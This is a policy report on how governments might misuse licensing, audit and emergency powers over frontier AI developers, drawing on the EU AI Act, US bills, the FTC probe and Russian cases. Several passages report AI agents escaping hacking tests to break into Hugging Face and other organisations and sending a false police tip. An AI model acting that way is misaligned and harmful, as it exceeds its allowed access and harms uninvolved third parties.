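# Safeguards Against State Misuse of Licensing and Audit Powers over AI Developers

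## What powers do governments hold over AI developers, and what counts as misusing them?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Lawmakers usually identify these firms by the computing power they use in training, their revenue or their spending. Until recently, as Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, governments learned of a new model when its maker announced it, unless the company chose to tell them sooner. The European Union and three American states now have laws aimed at frontier developers, several bills are before Congress, and some older American statutes also apply to these companies.

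An official with the power to suspend dangerous models can misuse it by threatening to suspend a model because its developer has criticised the government. Safeguards against misuse are the courts, procedures and legal wording that make such a threat hard to carry out while still letting officials act against dangerous models.

### The four basic powers

The mildest power is to demand information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's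 first requests for information*. American states rely more on requiring developers to report without being asked. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and within 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Governments can inspect AI developers themselves or have others do it. Under *Article 92*, the European Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to a model, including its source code, if the documents were not enough to judge compliance or if officials want to investigate a Union-wide risk. Illinois takes a lighter approach. Starting in January 2028, its SB 315 requires any developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent auditor annually. Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this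 requirement a first.

Firms most fear the power to stop a model. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders that immediately suspend or restrict a model before a full hearing. The bill limits these orders to imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

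Under a licensing power, nobody may act until the state approves, and the state can withdraw its approval. None of the AI laws enacted in the EU or the three states requires a developer to seek approval before it trains or releases a model. Export control comes closest to such a requirement. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies may not ship to some or all countries without a licence, and it can also notify a single firm in writing that a named activity needs one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes these "is informed" letters, which are usually unpublished.

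Governments enforce their other powers with fines. The EU maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a firm with €20 billion in turnover, that comes to €600 million. The maximum under the state laws is much lower, at $1 million for a first violation in all three (DLA Piper, 2026). The federal bills would impose daily fines, and a developer that defied a Homeland Security emergency order would owe $600 million after a month at the top rate of $20 million a day.

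The US government also has two older powers that Congress did not design for AI models. The first is its power as a buyer. It can refuse to buy from a developer, and if it designates a supplier a supply-chain risk, meaning a danger to government systems, agencies can exclude that supplier from procurement. The second is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the President collect information from industry and require companies to fill government orders first. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that made developers report on training runs and safety tests, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Institute for Law & AI also describes a use in which officials would ration chips to firms that meet safety conditions, but calls it unprecedentedly aggressive and thinks it unlikely. The Act's 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so its use now depends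 on what Congress has extended since.

The table sets out who held or sought each power in December 2026.

| Law or bill | Demand information | Inspect | Stop | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (powers live since August 2026) | Documents and answers on request | Model access, source code, outside experts | Restrict, withdraw or recall | Higher of €15M or 3% of turnover |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Incident reports, 72 hours | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | None | $1M, then up to $3M |
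| California SB 53 and SB 813 | Incident reports, 15 days (SB 53) | No audit duty in SB 53; SB 813 concerns private verifiers | None in SB 53 | Up to $1M for a first violation (SB 53) |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Incident reports, 72 hours | No audit duty | None | Up to $1M for a first violation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Incident reports, registration | Yearly audit; licensed verifiers for the largest firms | Commerce emergency orders | $1M per violation per day; $10M for breaching an emergency order |
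| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Incident reports, 15 days | Not a main feature | Homeland Security slowdown or shutdown orders | $2M a day; $20M for defying an emergency order |
| Export control | Through licence applications | Not its main use | Licence refusal; is-informed letters | For unlicensed exports |
| Procurement | By contract | By contract | Exclusion from government purchasing | Lost sales |
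| Defense Production Act (if in force) | Surveys and subpoenas | Records, by subpoena | Untested: reordering work, rationing chips | For disobeying an order |

The American rows may become outdated. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties in much of the area their frontier laws cover, while the plan outlined in a summary that Trahan circulated in November would preserve stricter state laws. A more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law would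 contain.

### Why governments want them

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers host and share AI models. The agents were supposed to be taking an internal test of hacking ability. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that there were more than 700 of them. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

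The victims had no part in the tests and no way of knowing about them. The main argument for public powers is that developers choose the risk while strangers bear some of it. Officials had little more information than the victims. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, told reporters that companies do file incident reports, but that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called the July escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

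Two years earlier, Belfield had argued for going further. A developer often discovers what a model can do only after training it, and by then someone can steal or misuse it. He therefore proposed that regulators review the largest training runs in advance and perhaps eventually approve them, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Nuclear plant operators must make a structured argument that their plants are safe, and he thought it would be no great burden to ask the same of a handful of very rich companies.

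The main alternative in Washington is voluntary. Six technology chief executives signed an accord with Trump in September that centres on internal and external safety auditors, and Trump has spoken of "self-policing". A firm can drop a voluntary commitment whenever it wishes, and the pressure to do so will be greatest when a competitor is about to pull ahead.

The break-ins make a good case for compulsory reporting and a fair one for inspection. They are weaker evidence for a power to order a halt, since both companies came forward themselves and it is far from clear that an official order would have arrived in time. The argument for emergency orders rests on a forecast that some later incident will be worse and some later developer less willing to stop voluntarily. That forecast is reasonable, and emergency powers should not be designed on the assumption that every developer will report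 promptly.

The Kill Switch bill covers systems offered to third parties, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). The bill might miss the Hugging Face attack that prompted it, because the attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Europe has the same problem. Some lawyers think the AI Act applies only to models already on the market, while a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says it applies once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. Drafters can close such gaps with broader wording, but that also gives officials more room to choose whom they pursue.

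### Misuse, coercion, expropriation and pretext

Misuse means using a power for a purpose other than the one for which the law granted it. A mistaken or severe decision is not misuse if it was made for the purpose the law intended. EU law has much the same concept, and its courts can annul an official act for "misuse of powers."

Coercion means threatening or imposing a legal burden to obtain a concession that the state could not lawfully order. A regulator who tells a developer to repair a flaw or take the model off the market is bargaining within the law, because she could order the repair. Article 93 sets out a procedure for such bargaining, in which a developer offers safety commitments during talks and the Commission makes them binding. An official who used those talks to ask the firm to drop a lawsuit or dismiss an outspoken researcher would be coercing it, and if the firm gave way,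 there might be no order for a court to review.

Expropriation is the taking of a firm's property or of control over the firm. In direct expropriation, title passes to the state or to someone the state has chosen. In indirect expropriation, regulation or taxation has the same effect by destroying the firm's value or its owners' control. Most regulation costs firms money but falls far short of expropriation. A single fine of 3 percent of turnover would be unlikely to qualify, but an indefinite ban on a company's only product could.

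A pretext is a stated lawful reason that conceals the real one. Misuse usually involves a pretext, but an official who publicly announces that he is using his power to punish a critic has misused it without one.

Three invented companies show where these definitions bite.

Alder's best model helps a tester design a nerve agent. So do models from two competitors, one of them run by a donor to the governing party. The regulator suspends all three models for sixty days, as the law allows, and Alder loses most of a year's profit. The order is harsh, and it may be excessive if a filter would have solved the problem within a week. Alder can make that argument in court. But the order isn't misuse, because the regulator acted for the purpose the legislature intended and suspended every model that had the problem, including the one from the donor's company. It isn't expropriation either, because Alder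 keeps its model and its owners keep the company.

Suppose Birch's founder has spent a year publicly criticizing the government. During a test, Birch's agents break into a hospital network, and the regulator suspends the model on the same terms it gave a company that had not criticized the government after a similar break-in. The suspension is not a misuse of power, even though ministers are delighted by it, provided that the regulator would have ordered it anyway. If criticizing the government protected a firm from enforcement, any developer with a poor safety record could use that protection.

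A hypothetical AI developer, Cedar, files an incident report two days late. Other firms that did the same received a reminder. But Cedar's chief executive has just testified against a government bill, and within a week the regulator opens an investigation, demands the source code and hints at the maximum fine. The violation is real, but it is a pretext. The regulator is misusing its power because it is acting on the testimony. This becomes coercion if someone tells Cedar that the investigation will end once the chief executive recants, and indirect expropriation if a suspension follows and lasts until the owners hand control to a buyer the minister prefers.

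The hardest case lies between Birch and Cedar. A regulator might order a critic's truly dangerous model out of use when it would have ignored the same danger at a friendlier firm. The order is misuse by the definition above, yet a court that cancels it puts a dangerous model back into use. Understaffed regulators will often face this problem because they cannot pursue everyone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its job.

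A dispute of this kind is already developing. Newsit, relaying Bloomberg's anonymous sources, reports that the European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January; the Commission confirms only that it has requested information. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. On the public facts, the charge looks weak so far, since the firms disclosed the break-ins themselves and the Commission sent its earlier questions to the largest companies generally. But Virkkunen has said that other developers also had incidents, so if the Commission opens formal cases against only these two, it should be able to explain why.

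### Misuse is not capture

Whereas misuse involves the state pressuring developers, regulatory capture occurs when developers influence the regulator to serve them instead of the public. A captured regulator accepts weak audits or writes rules that only incumbents can afford to follow. Both can happen at once, as when a well-connected developer persuades officials to investigate a rival.

Industry capture and state misuse call for different protections, and a remedy for one can leave the other untouched. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state licenses to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. To get a licence, a verifier would have to demonstrate its independence "from the artificial intelligence industry". This requirement protects against capture, but it does not address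 misuse by the official who would grant the licence and could revoke it, an Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce.

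## How does a safety power become a means of coercion?

An official can often get a concession without using a power at all, because the firm works out what a fight would cost and gives way first. Suppose a regulator threatens to suspend a developer's model unless the developer dismisses an outspoken researcher. The firm gives in if the concession would cost it less than resisting, and the cost of resisting is roughly:

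(daily loss × days until relief) + (chance of losing × lasting loss) + legal costs

Relief is whatever ends the suspension, such as a court ruling or the order's expiry. The lasting loss is what the firm suffers if it fights and loses, such as a permanent ban or the permanent loss of customers.

An official who threatens a firm to win a concession also takes a risk. If the threat works, he never has to defend an order in court, but if it fails, the firm may publish the threat, a judge may rebuke him, and legislators may call him in to explain himself. He will make the threat when the concession is worth the risk to him.

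### A worked example

In May 2026 Anthropic put its run rate, a year's revenue at the current pace, at $47 billion. If, for illustration, one model brought in 20 percent of that, suspending it would cost about $26 million a day in sales. The loss would be about $460 million over 18 days, the length of Anthropic's suspension in June 2026, and $1.16 billion over 45 days, one limit that lawmakers might set on an emergency order.

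The figures for the other terms are invented: a 30 percent chance of losing, a lasting loss of $2 billion and legal costs of $20 million. Resisting then costs about $1.08 billion if relief takes 18 days and $1.78 billion if it takes 45. A firm that values the concession at $1.5 billion would resist if relief took 18 days but concede if it took 45, although the demand and the law are the same.

Each safeguard changes one of these terms or raises the official's own cost.

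| Term | How a safeguard can change it |
|---|---|
| Daily loss | The order restricts the dangerous function and leaves the rest of the model in use |
| Days until relief | Courts hear the case quickly, or the order lapses |
| Chance of losing | The law lists specific grounds, and independent judges apply them |
| Lasting loss | The law caps fines and keeps investigations confidential |
| Legal costs | A firm that wins recovers its costs |
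| Official's own cost | Officials must publish their reasons and record their contacts with the firm |

If clearer legal grounds cut the firm's chance of losing to 15 percent, resisting for 45 days would cost it $1.48 billion, and it would narrowly choose to fight.

Quick relief and low legal costs help developers who are being coerced, but they also help a developer whose model really is dangerous. Requiring regulators to give specific grounds and publish their reasons targets misuse better, because it makes a pretext harder to defend, while a regulator with good evidence loses little by setting it out.

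The example probably overstates the daily loss by not counting customers who would switch to the firm's other models, but its revenue figure is also out of date. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which on the same 20 percent assumption raises the loss to about $37 million a day, or $1.64 billion over 45 days. But Anthropic also held nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. With that much money it can wait 45 days for a judge, but a start-up with one product and four months of cash can't.

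For a rich firm, then, the lasting loss matters more, and the formula understates the harm the state can do because it counts that loss only if the firm is defeated. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale that its dispute with the Pentagon could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay buying or demand extra contractual protection. This is the company's own claim, and lawyers have strong reasons to list too many risks in a prospectus. Still, it's plausible that a hospital or bank would hesitate to build on a model that the government might switch off again.

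An order can also harm a developer more than its wording suggests. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June, the company disabled them for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

An official who has won one concession may come back for another. A firm that expects this may fight a demand that seems too small to justify the legal fees.

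### Vague standards and selective enforcement

Suppose a law forbids developers to release a model that poses an "unreasonable risk" but doesn't define the term. Every large model gives somebody bad advice every day, so an official can find a violation by any developer and choose which one to punish. In this report's formal model, vagueness raises every firm's chance of losing a case. The government doesn't pursue firms that stay on good terms with it, so they never learn how much their chance has risen.

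A firm singled out in this way can't easily defend itself by saying it did nothing wrong. It has to show that other firms did the same thing and weren't penalised, and most of the proof is in the regulator's files.

Anthropic warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. TuttoTech's *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) lists the measures the company had in mind: investigations, stricter enforcement than its competitors face, and worse treatment in government purchasing and in visa decisions for its staff. A safeguard written into an AI statute would not cover visa decisions, which have nothing to do with AI safety.

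Precise rules would prevent much coercion of this kind, but they leave gaps like the one in the Kill Switch bill. Some vagueness is therefore unavoidable, which makes the other safeguards more important.

### Delay

When a firm needs approval before it can act, an official can hurt it by delaying the decision. The firm loses sales while it waits and has no refusal to appeal. Delay is especially harmful to AI developers because their products age quickly. A model that leads the market in March may be ordinary by September, so an approval that arrives six months late can be worth very little.

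A regulator may be slow because it is being careful. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time, and the staff may be waiting for the developer to answer a question. Approving the model automatically after a deadline would protect the firm, but it would also let a dangerous model through whenever the tests ran long. A better compromise seems to be requiring the regulator either to decide by the deadline or to give the firm a written explanation of what it still needs, which the firm could show a judge.

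### Informal threats: the Missouri letters

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots. A campaign group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and some had put Donald Trump last. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) argued that the company might be misrepresenting its service to consumers, which would bring it under Missouri's law against deceptive business practices. He also hinted that it could lose its "safe harbor", the federal immunity for platforms that carry what other people write.

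Bailey wanted to know whether Microsoft had designed its algorithms to disfavour people for their politics, or had reason to believe they did so in practice. He asked for all its documents on suppressing or downgrading particular inputs, and for everything on the training data, weighting and design behind the unfavourable ranking of Trump.

Bailey described this to Microsoft as "voluntary compliance", but the Missouri Attorney General's Office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, called it a "formal demand letter". Bailey also told Microsoft that its Copilot was one of three chatbots that had ranked Trump last, while the press release names the three as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini. An attorney general preparing a fraud case would normally establish which products had ranked Trump last before writing to their manufacturers.

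If a company secretly tuned its chatbot against one party and advertised it as neutral, customers could fairly complain of deception, and Bailey's question about deliberate design addresses that possibility. But ranking presidents on antisemitism is a matter of opinion, and his demand for documents about Trump's ranking in particular makes it look as if he objected to the unflattering answer itself. Brown (2025), writing in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, accused Bailey of harassing the companies.

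Bailey never asked anyone to change an answer, but it is hard to see what else would have satisfied him. A state almost certainly could not order a company to rank a president more favorably.

The bargaining model explains why a letter like this might work. Nobody had suspended anything, so the daily loss was zero, and resisting mainly meant hiring lawyers, searching documents and accepting some risk of a lawsuit. But conceding was even less trouble. A company could take an afternoon to change how its chatbot answers questions about one politician, and outsiders would probably never know. Informal threats are best suited to such small, invisible concessions. They also leave a judge with little to review, although courts have tests for when official pressure becomes unlawful.

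In the same letter, Bailey recalled Missouri's own challenge to informal pressure, a lawsuit over federal officials "browbeating" social media companies into removing lawful posts under President Biden. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* notes that Representative Jim Jordan had subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their AI products, while Bailey was now complaining, in effect, that the companies had not censored them enough. A developer facing both officials could be in trouble whichever way it adjusted its model.

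### Conditions on approval and purchase

An agency that can refuse permission can also grant it on conditions. This power can become a means of coercion when a condition has nothing to do with the reason for requiring permission.

In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips, which developers use to train and run advanced AI, to approved customers in China under a revenue-sharing arrangement. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) uses the episode to argue that American security controls have turned into commercial negotiation. A payment doesn't make a chip less useful to a foreign army. Officials may have approved the sales because they decided that the danger was small, or that it was worth keeping Chinese companies dependent on American hardware, but neither reason explains the payment.

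The government can attach conditions to its purchases too. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. If an agency ended a contract because a model did not meet these requirements, the vendor would have to pay for removing the model.

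As written, the order is fairly mild. The government, like any buyer, may decide what to buy, and Trump acknowledged that it should be hesitant to regulate models sold privately. He also allowed vendors to comply by disclosing how they had instructed and tested their models. But "neutral" is a vague standard, and the official who applies it works for a politician with a strong interest in how the models answer. The order may also affect users outside government, because maintaining a separate version for federal agencies costs money and a developer may prefer to change the model that everyone uses.

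### Criteria that drift

The *Woke AI* order was about content from the start, but a power that begins with safety can also become a means of controlling content if the law never defines the harm it exists to prevent. Gupta and Reddie describe a similar drift in American AI controls, though towards trade rather than content, in which "security" became "a label attached to whatever threshold was convenient". The controls used computing power as a stand-in for danger, and officials never settled what "weaponization" of AI meant. When the Commerce Department announced in 2025 that it would withdraw a broad set of export rules, it stressed the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy rather than the misuse the rules were supposed to prevent.

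Two policy reversals are weak evidence of a general pattern, especially since a new president had taken office and might simply have disagreed with the old one. But the mechanism is plausible, because an official who doesn't have to show a specific harm can tighten or relax a rule for any reason. Such an official could cite safety to restrict models that help people build weapons, then models that spread falsehoods, and eventually models that criticise the president.

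Gupta and Reddie propose defining weaponization by what a system is used for or can demonstrably do, and testing for that. This would help, but their definition includes psychological harm, which they take to cover systems that generate targeted propaganda. Bailey's press release called the chatbots' answers "AI-generated propaganda masquerading as fact". An official who shared his view could try to bring political answers under the definition. Limiting a licensing law to physical harm and cyberattacks would prevent this, though it would leave real propaganda campaigns to other laws.

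### Using audited secrets for other purposes

Inspectors may see a developer's source code, security weaknesses, accident records and employees' messages. An official could pass the code to a favoured competitor, leak an embarrassing incident before a share sale, or search the messages for unrelated offences. Such misuse mainly increases the lasting harm to the developer, because a judge can lift a suspension but can't undo what a competitor has learned about a design.

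Rules should restrict what officials may use such information for, whoever holds it, and require a record of who has seen it. They should not ban sharing, because an agency that discovers a model helping someone to attack a power grid should tell the people who defend the grid.

One American official already holds both a safety role and an enforcement role. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. He also co-chairs a Trump task force that told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Nothing published suggests that he has misused a report, but a company that reports an incident to the task force is also telling the head of an agency that can investigate the company.

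### The FTC investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI developers over possible harm to consumers. The targets include OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research group that both companies had used to analyse their incidents (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of about 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company began pitching investors on one of the largest share sales in history (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

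An impartial regulator would have had good reason to investigate. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and that the company disclosed in September that its models had interacted unexpectedly with government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. One of Anthropic's models had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The public was also worried. In a poll cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

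The same facts can also be read as coercion. Anthropic was suing the administration, had supported political groups and had said it would continue to do so. It is the only company the FTC has named in confirming that it summoned executives, and the summons came on a particularly bad day for the company. Curi wrote that the administration's focus on Anthropic "appears to confirm" the company's warning of disproportionate scrutiny.

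That goes further than the evidence. The FTC spokesperson also told Curi that people at other AI companies had received demands to testify, without identifying them. The timing is also less suspicious than it looks, because eleven days earlier, Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* had reported an anonymous source's claim that the agency planned to question top executives at both companies. OpenAI received its subpoena on the same day as Anthropic. On the public record, the investigation looks more like the case of Birch, the critic whose agents broke into a hospital network, than the case of Cedar, whom the regulator pursued over a late form.

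But the public record is thin, and a coercive investigation could produce the same record. Its subpoenas would cite real incidents and be as long, and the firm would pay as much to answer them. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models, but a proper investigation could also do both. By early November the FTC had accused neither company of breaking the law.

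Better evidence would include which companies' executives had to testify and whether they were asked only about the incidents. The terms of any settlement would be more revealing. An agreement to tighten controls on test agents would be ordinary bargaining, but a promise to drop Anthropic's lawsuit or stop funding political groups would suggest coercion. Lawyers usually negotiate such terms in private, so if Anthropic accepted, the public might learn only that the FTC had closed its investigation.

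## How have states used tax, criminal and licensing law to seize or discipline firms?

One Russian settlement of this kind became public. In July 2000, Vladimir Gusinsky agreed to sell his media company to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas monopoly. An annex to the contract, signed by a government minister, released both sides from the deal unless prosecutors dropped a fraud case against Gusinsky.

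### Gusinsky and Media-Most

Gusinsky was the majority shareholder of Media-Most. Its television channel, NTV, regularly criticised the government, particularly over the war in Chechnya, according to the press-freedom group CPJ's *European Court of Human Rights condemns Russia in media case* (2004). Media-Most was also in a bitter dispute with Gazprom over its debts. After Gazprom broke off talks, special units from the prosecutor's office and the security service searched Media-Most's offices, and in March 2000 an investigator opened a criminal case, alleging that Gusinsky had used sham transactions to take a television channel worth $10 million from a state company.

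The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004) describes how prosecutors summoned Gusinsky in June as a witness in another case, then arrested him when he returned from abroad to attend. During his three days in prison, the acting press minister, Mikhail Lesin, offered to drop the charges if he sold Media-Most to Gazprom at a price Gazprom would set. The investigator then released him but barred him from leaving the country.

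On 20 July Gusinsky signed the agreement, which would give the government a television channel. Its annex also required Media-Most's owners and executives to avoid statements that would discredit state institutions. Six days after the signing, the investigator closed the case, writing that Gusinsky had made up for much of the harm by "voluntarily" transferring his shares to a company under state control.

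Prison is a stronger threat than a suspended product because the person who decides whether to concede is the one who would be imprisoned. An executive facing prison may give up property that belongs partly to other shareholders.

Gusinsky left Russia on the day the case closed, and Media-Most repudiated the sale, claiming that he had signed under duress. Gazprom then complained to prosecutors about Media-Most's loans, and eight days later the same investigator opened a new fraud case. Spanish police arrested Gusinsky that December, but a Spanish court refused to extradite him and listed the annex among several peculiar features of the case.

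Gazprom, which already owned 46 percent of NTV, took over the channel's board in April 2001 and sent in a new management team, which occupied the station by force. Within three days it had also closed a Media-Most newspaper and locked out the staff of a magazine, according to CPJ's *Attacks on the Press 2001*. In May a Moscow court ruled for Gazprom in a suit over the collateral for a $262 million loan, including another 19 percent of NTV, the Jamestown Foundation's *Gazprom formally wins controlling stake in NTV* reported. Gazprom officials called the takeovers strictly business, according to PBS (2001), and Media-Most did have large debts.

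Russian courts did little to help Gusinsky in time. When his lawyers challenged his detention, a Moscow court closed the matter because he had already been freed. A district judge found the second fraud case unlawful, but a higher court reversed her ruling ten days later, holding that nobody could appeal a decision to open an investigation.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled in May 2004, when Gazprom had already run NTV for three years. The judges accepted that an objective observer could have suspected Gusinsky of fraud. But they found his detention unlawful, partly because an amnesty covered holders of a state honour he had received, and the investigator had recorded the honour. They found unanimously that Russia had breached Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids states to restrict rights for undeclared purposes. They wrote that criminal proceedings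 are not meant "to be used as part of commercial bargaining strategies". Russia had not disputed the minister's signature. Gusinsky had claimed more than €2 million for lawyers and a token 87 cents for distress. The court awarded him €88,000 for legal costs.

### Yukos

The owners of Yukos, a Russian oil company, had no document like that annex. Its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was a fierce critic of President Vladimir Putin, according to AP (2025). In court papers reproduced on the legal database lagen.nu, Khodorkovsky later claimed that he had once hinted to Putin at corruption in a purchase by Rosneft, the state oil company, and that Putin replied by reminding him of Yukos's unresolved tax problems.

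Yukos did have tax problems. It sold oil through 22 trading companies in low-tax parts of Russia, and most of them had no staff, no assets and no presence at their registered addresses. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of OAO Neftyanaya Kompaniya Yukos v. Russia* (2011), local inspectors finished an audit in spring 2003 and found fairly minor errors, which Yukos corrected. In December the Tax Ministry audited the year 2000 again and reported the whole scheme.

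The ministry's demand for that year, issued in April 2004, was for 99 billion roubles, about €2.9 billion. Less than half of this was unpaid tax, and the rest was interest and a 40 percent penalty. On 14 April the ministry asked a court to freeze Yukos's assets. Yukos received the demand on 15 April and had until the next day to pay. Before the trial Yukos's lawyers had four days to study at least 43,000 pages of evidence, although the government argued that the company already had these documents.

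Assessments for the next three years brought Yukos's total bill to about 580 billion roubles, or roughly €15 billion, based on the yearly figures in the European Court of Human Rights' *European Court finds Russia did not misuse legal proceedings to destroy YUKOS* (2011). Yukos also had to pay the bailiffs a 7 percent fee, more than €1 billion, before it could start paying the debt.

To collect the money, the authorities decided to sell Yuganskneftegaz, Yukos's main production subsidiary. Yukos had other assets and apparently didn't object to selling them. At an auction on 19 December 2004, a company called Baykalfinansgrup won about 77 percent of the subsidiary for $9.4 billion. Its only rival, a Gazprom company, did not bid, apparently because an American bankruptcy court had forbidden it to take part. Rosneft had bought Baykalfinansgrup by the end of the month.

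Foreign banks that had lent money to Yukos petitioned for its bankruptcy, and Rosneft later took over the debt. A Moscow court declared Yukos bankrupt in August 2006, and the trustee sold its remaining assets for about $33 billion. The company ceased to exist in November 2007.

Yukos won part of its case against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights in 2011. The judges found that the company had too little time to prepare its defence, that a Russian court had changed the time limit for penalties after the fact, and that the authorities had enforced the debt too quickly and rigidly. But they accepted that Yukos had run a fraudulent scheme and that the underlying taxes were lawful. All seven judges rejected the claim that Russia had misused the proceedings to destroy the company and take its assets.

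In *Case of OAO Neftyanaya Kompaniya Yukos v. Russia* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights ordered Russia to pay the shareholders €1.87 billion for the unlawful penalties and the excessive part of the bailiffs' fee. Yukos had asked for almost €38 billion, its estimated value on the day of the auction, but the court was not persuaded that the company would have survived if the state had behaved properly.

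In the same year, an arbitration tribunal in The Hague found that Russia had unlawfully expropriated Yukos and awarded the former majority shareholders more than $50 billion, according to Meerdink's *Dutch Supreme Court brings Yukos saga to an end* (2025). This was about twenty times what Strasbourg awarded.

### Why Strasbourg and the arbitrators disagreed

The European Court of Human Rights was judging the Russian government's intentions, and it required "incontrovertible and direct proof" of an improper purpose. The court has since relaxed this demanding test. Because the judges had already accepted that the tax debt was genuine, they presumed that Russia had acted legitimately in collecting it and left Yukos to prove otherwise. Yukos could cite political statements and the prosecution of its owners, but the judges thought these had little value as evidence.

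The arbitrators had to decide whether Russia had expropriated the shareholders' investment. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, allows a state to expropriate only for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process and with compensation. A state owes no compensation for collecting a lawful tax, so the tribunal also had to decide whether Russia was really collecting tax. It could infer the answer from the whole course of events, and The Jerusalem Post reported that the tribunal found the expropriation illegal and political.

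The arbitrators' method seems better suited to cases like this. Officials rarely write down an improper purpose, so a test that demands direct proof will mostly catch careless ones such as Lesin. Taken alone, any step against Yukos has an innocent explanation. A ministry may reopen an audit when it suspects fraud, and bailiffs may sell the asset that covers most of the debt. It is harder to explain innocently why the bailiffs passed over assets the company could have survived without, and why a state company owned its most valuable asset within two weeks.

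### Arbitration as a remedy

Investor-state arbitration lets a foreign investor bring a claim against a government before an independent tribunal instead of in that government's courts. If the investor wins, courts in other countries can enforce the award against the state's property there.

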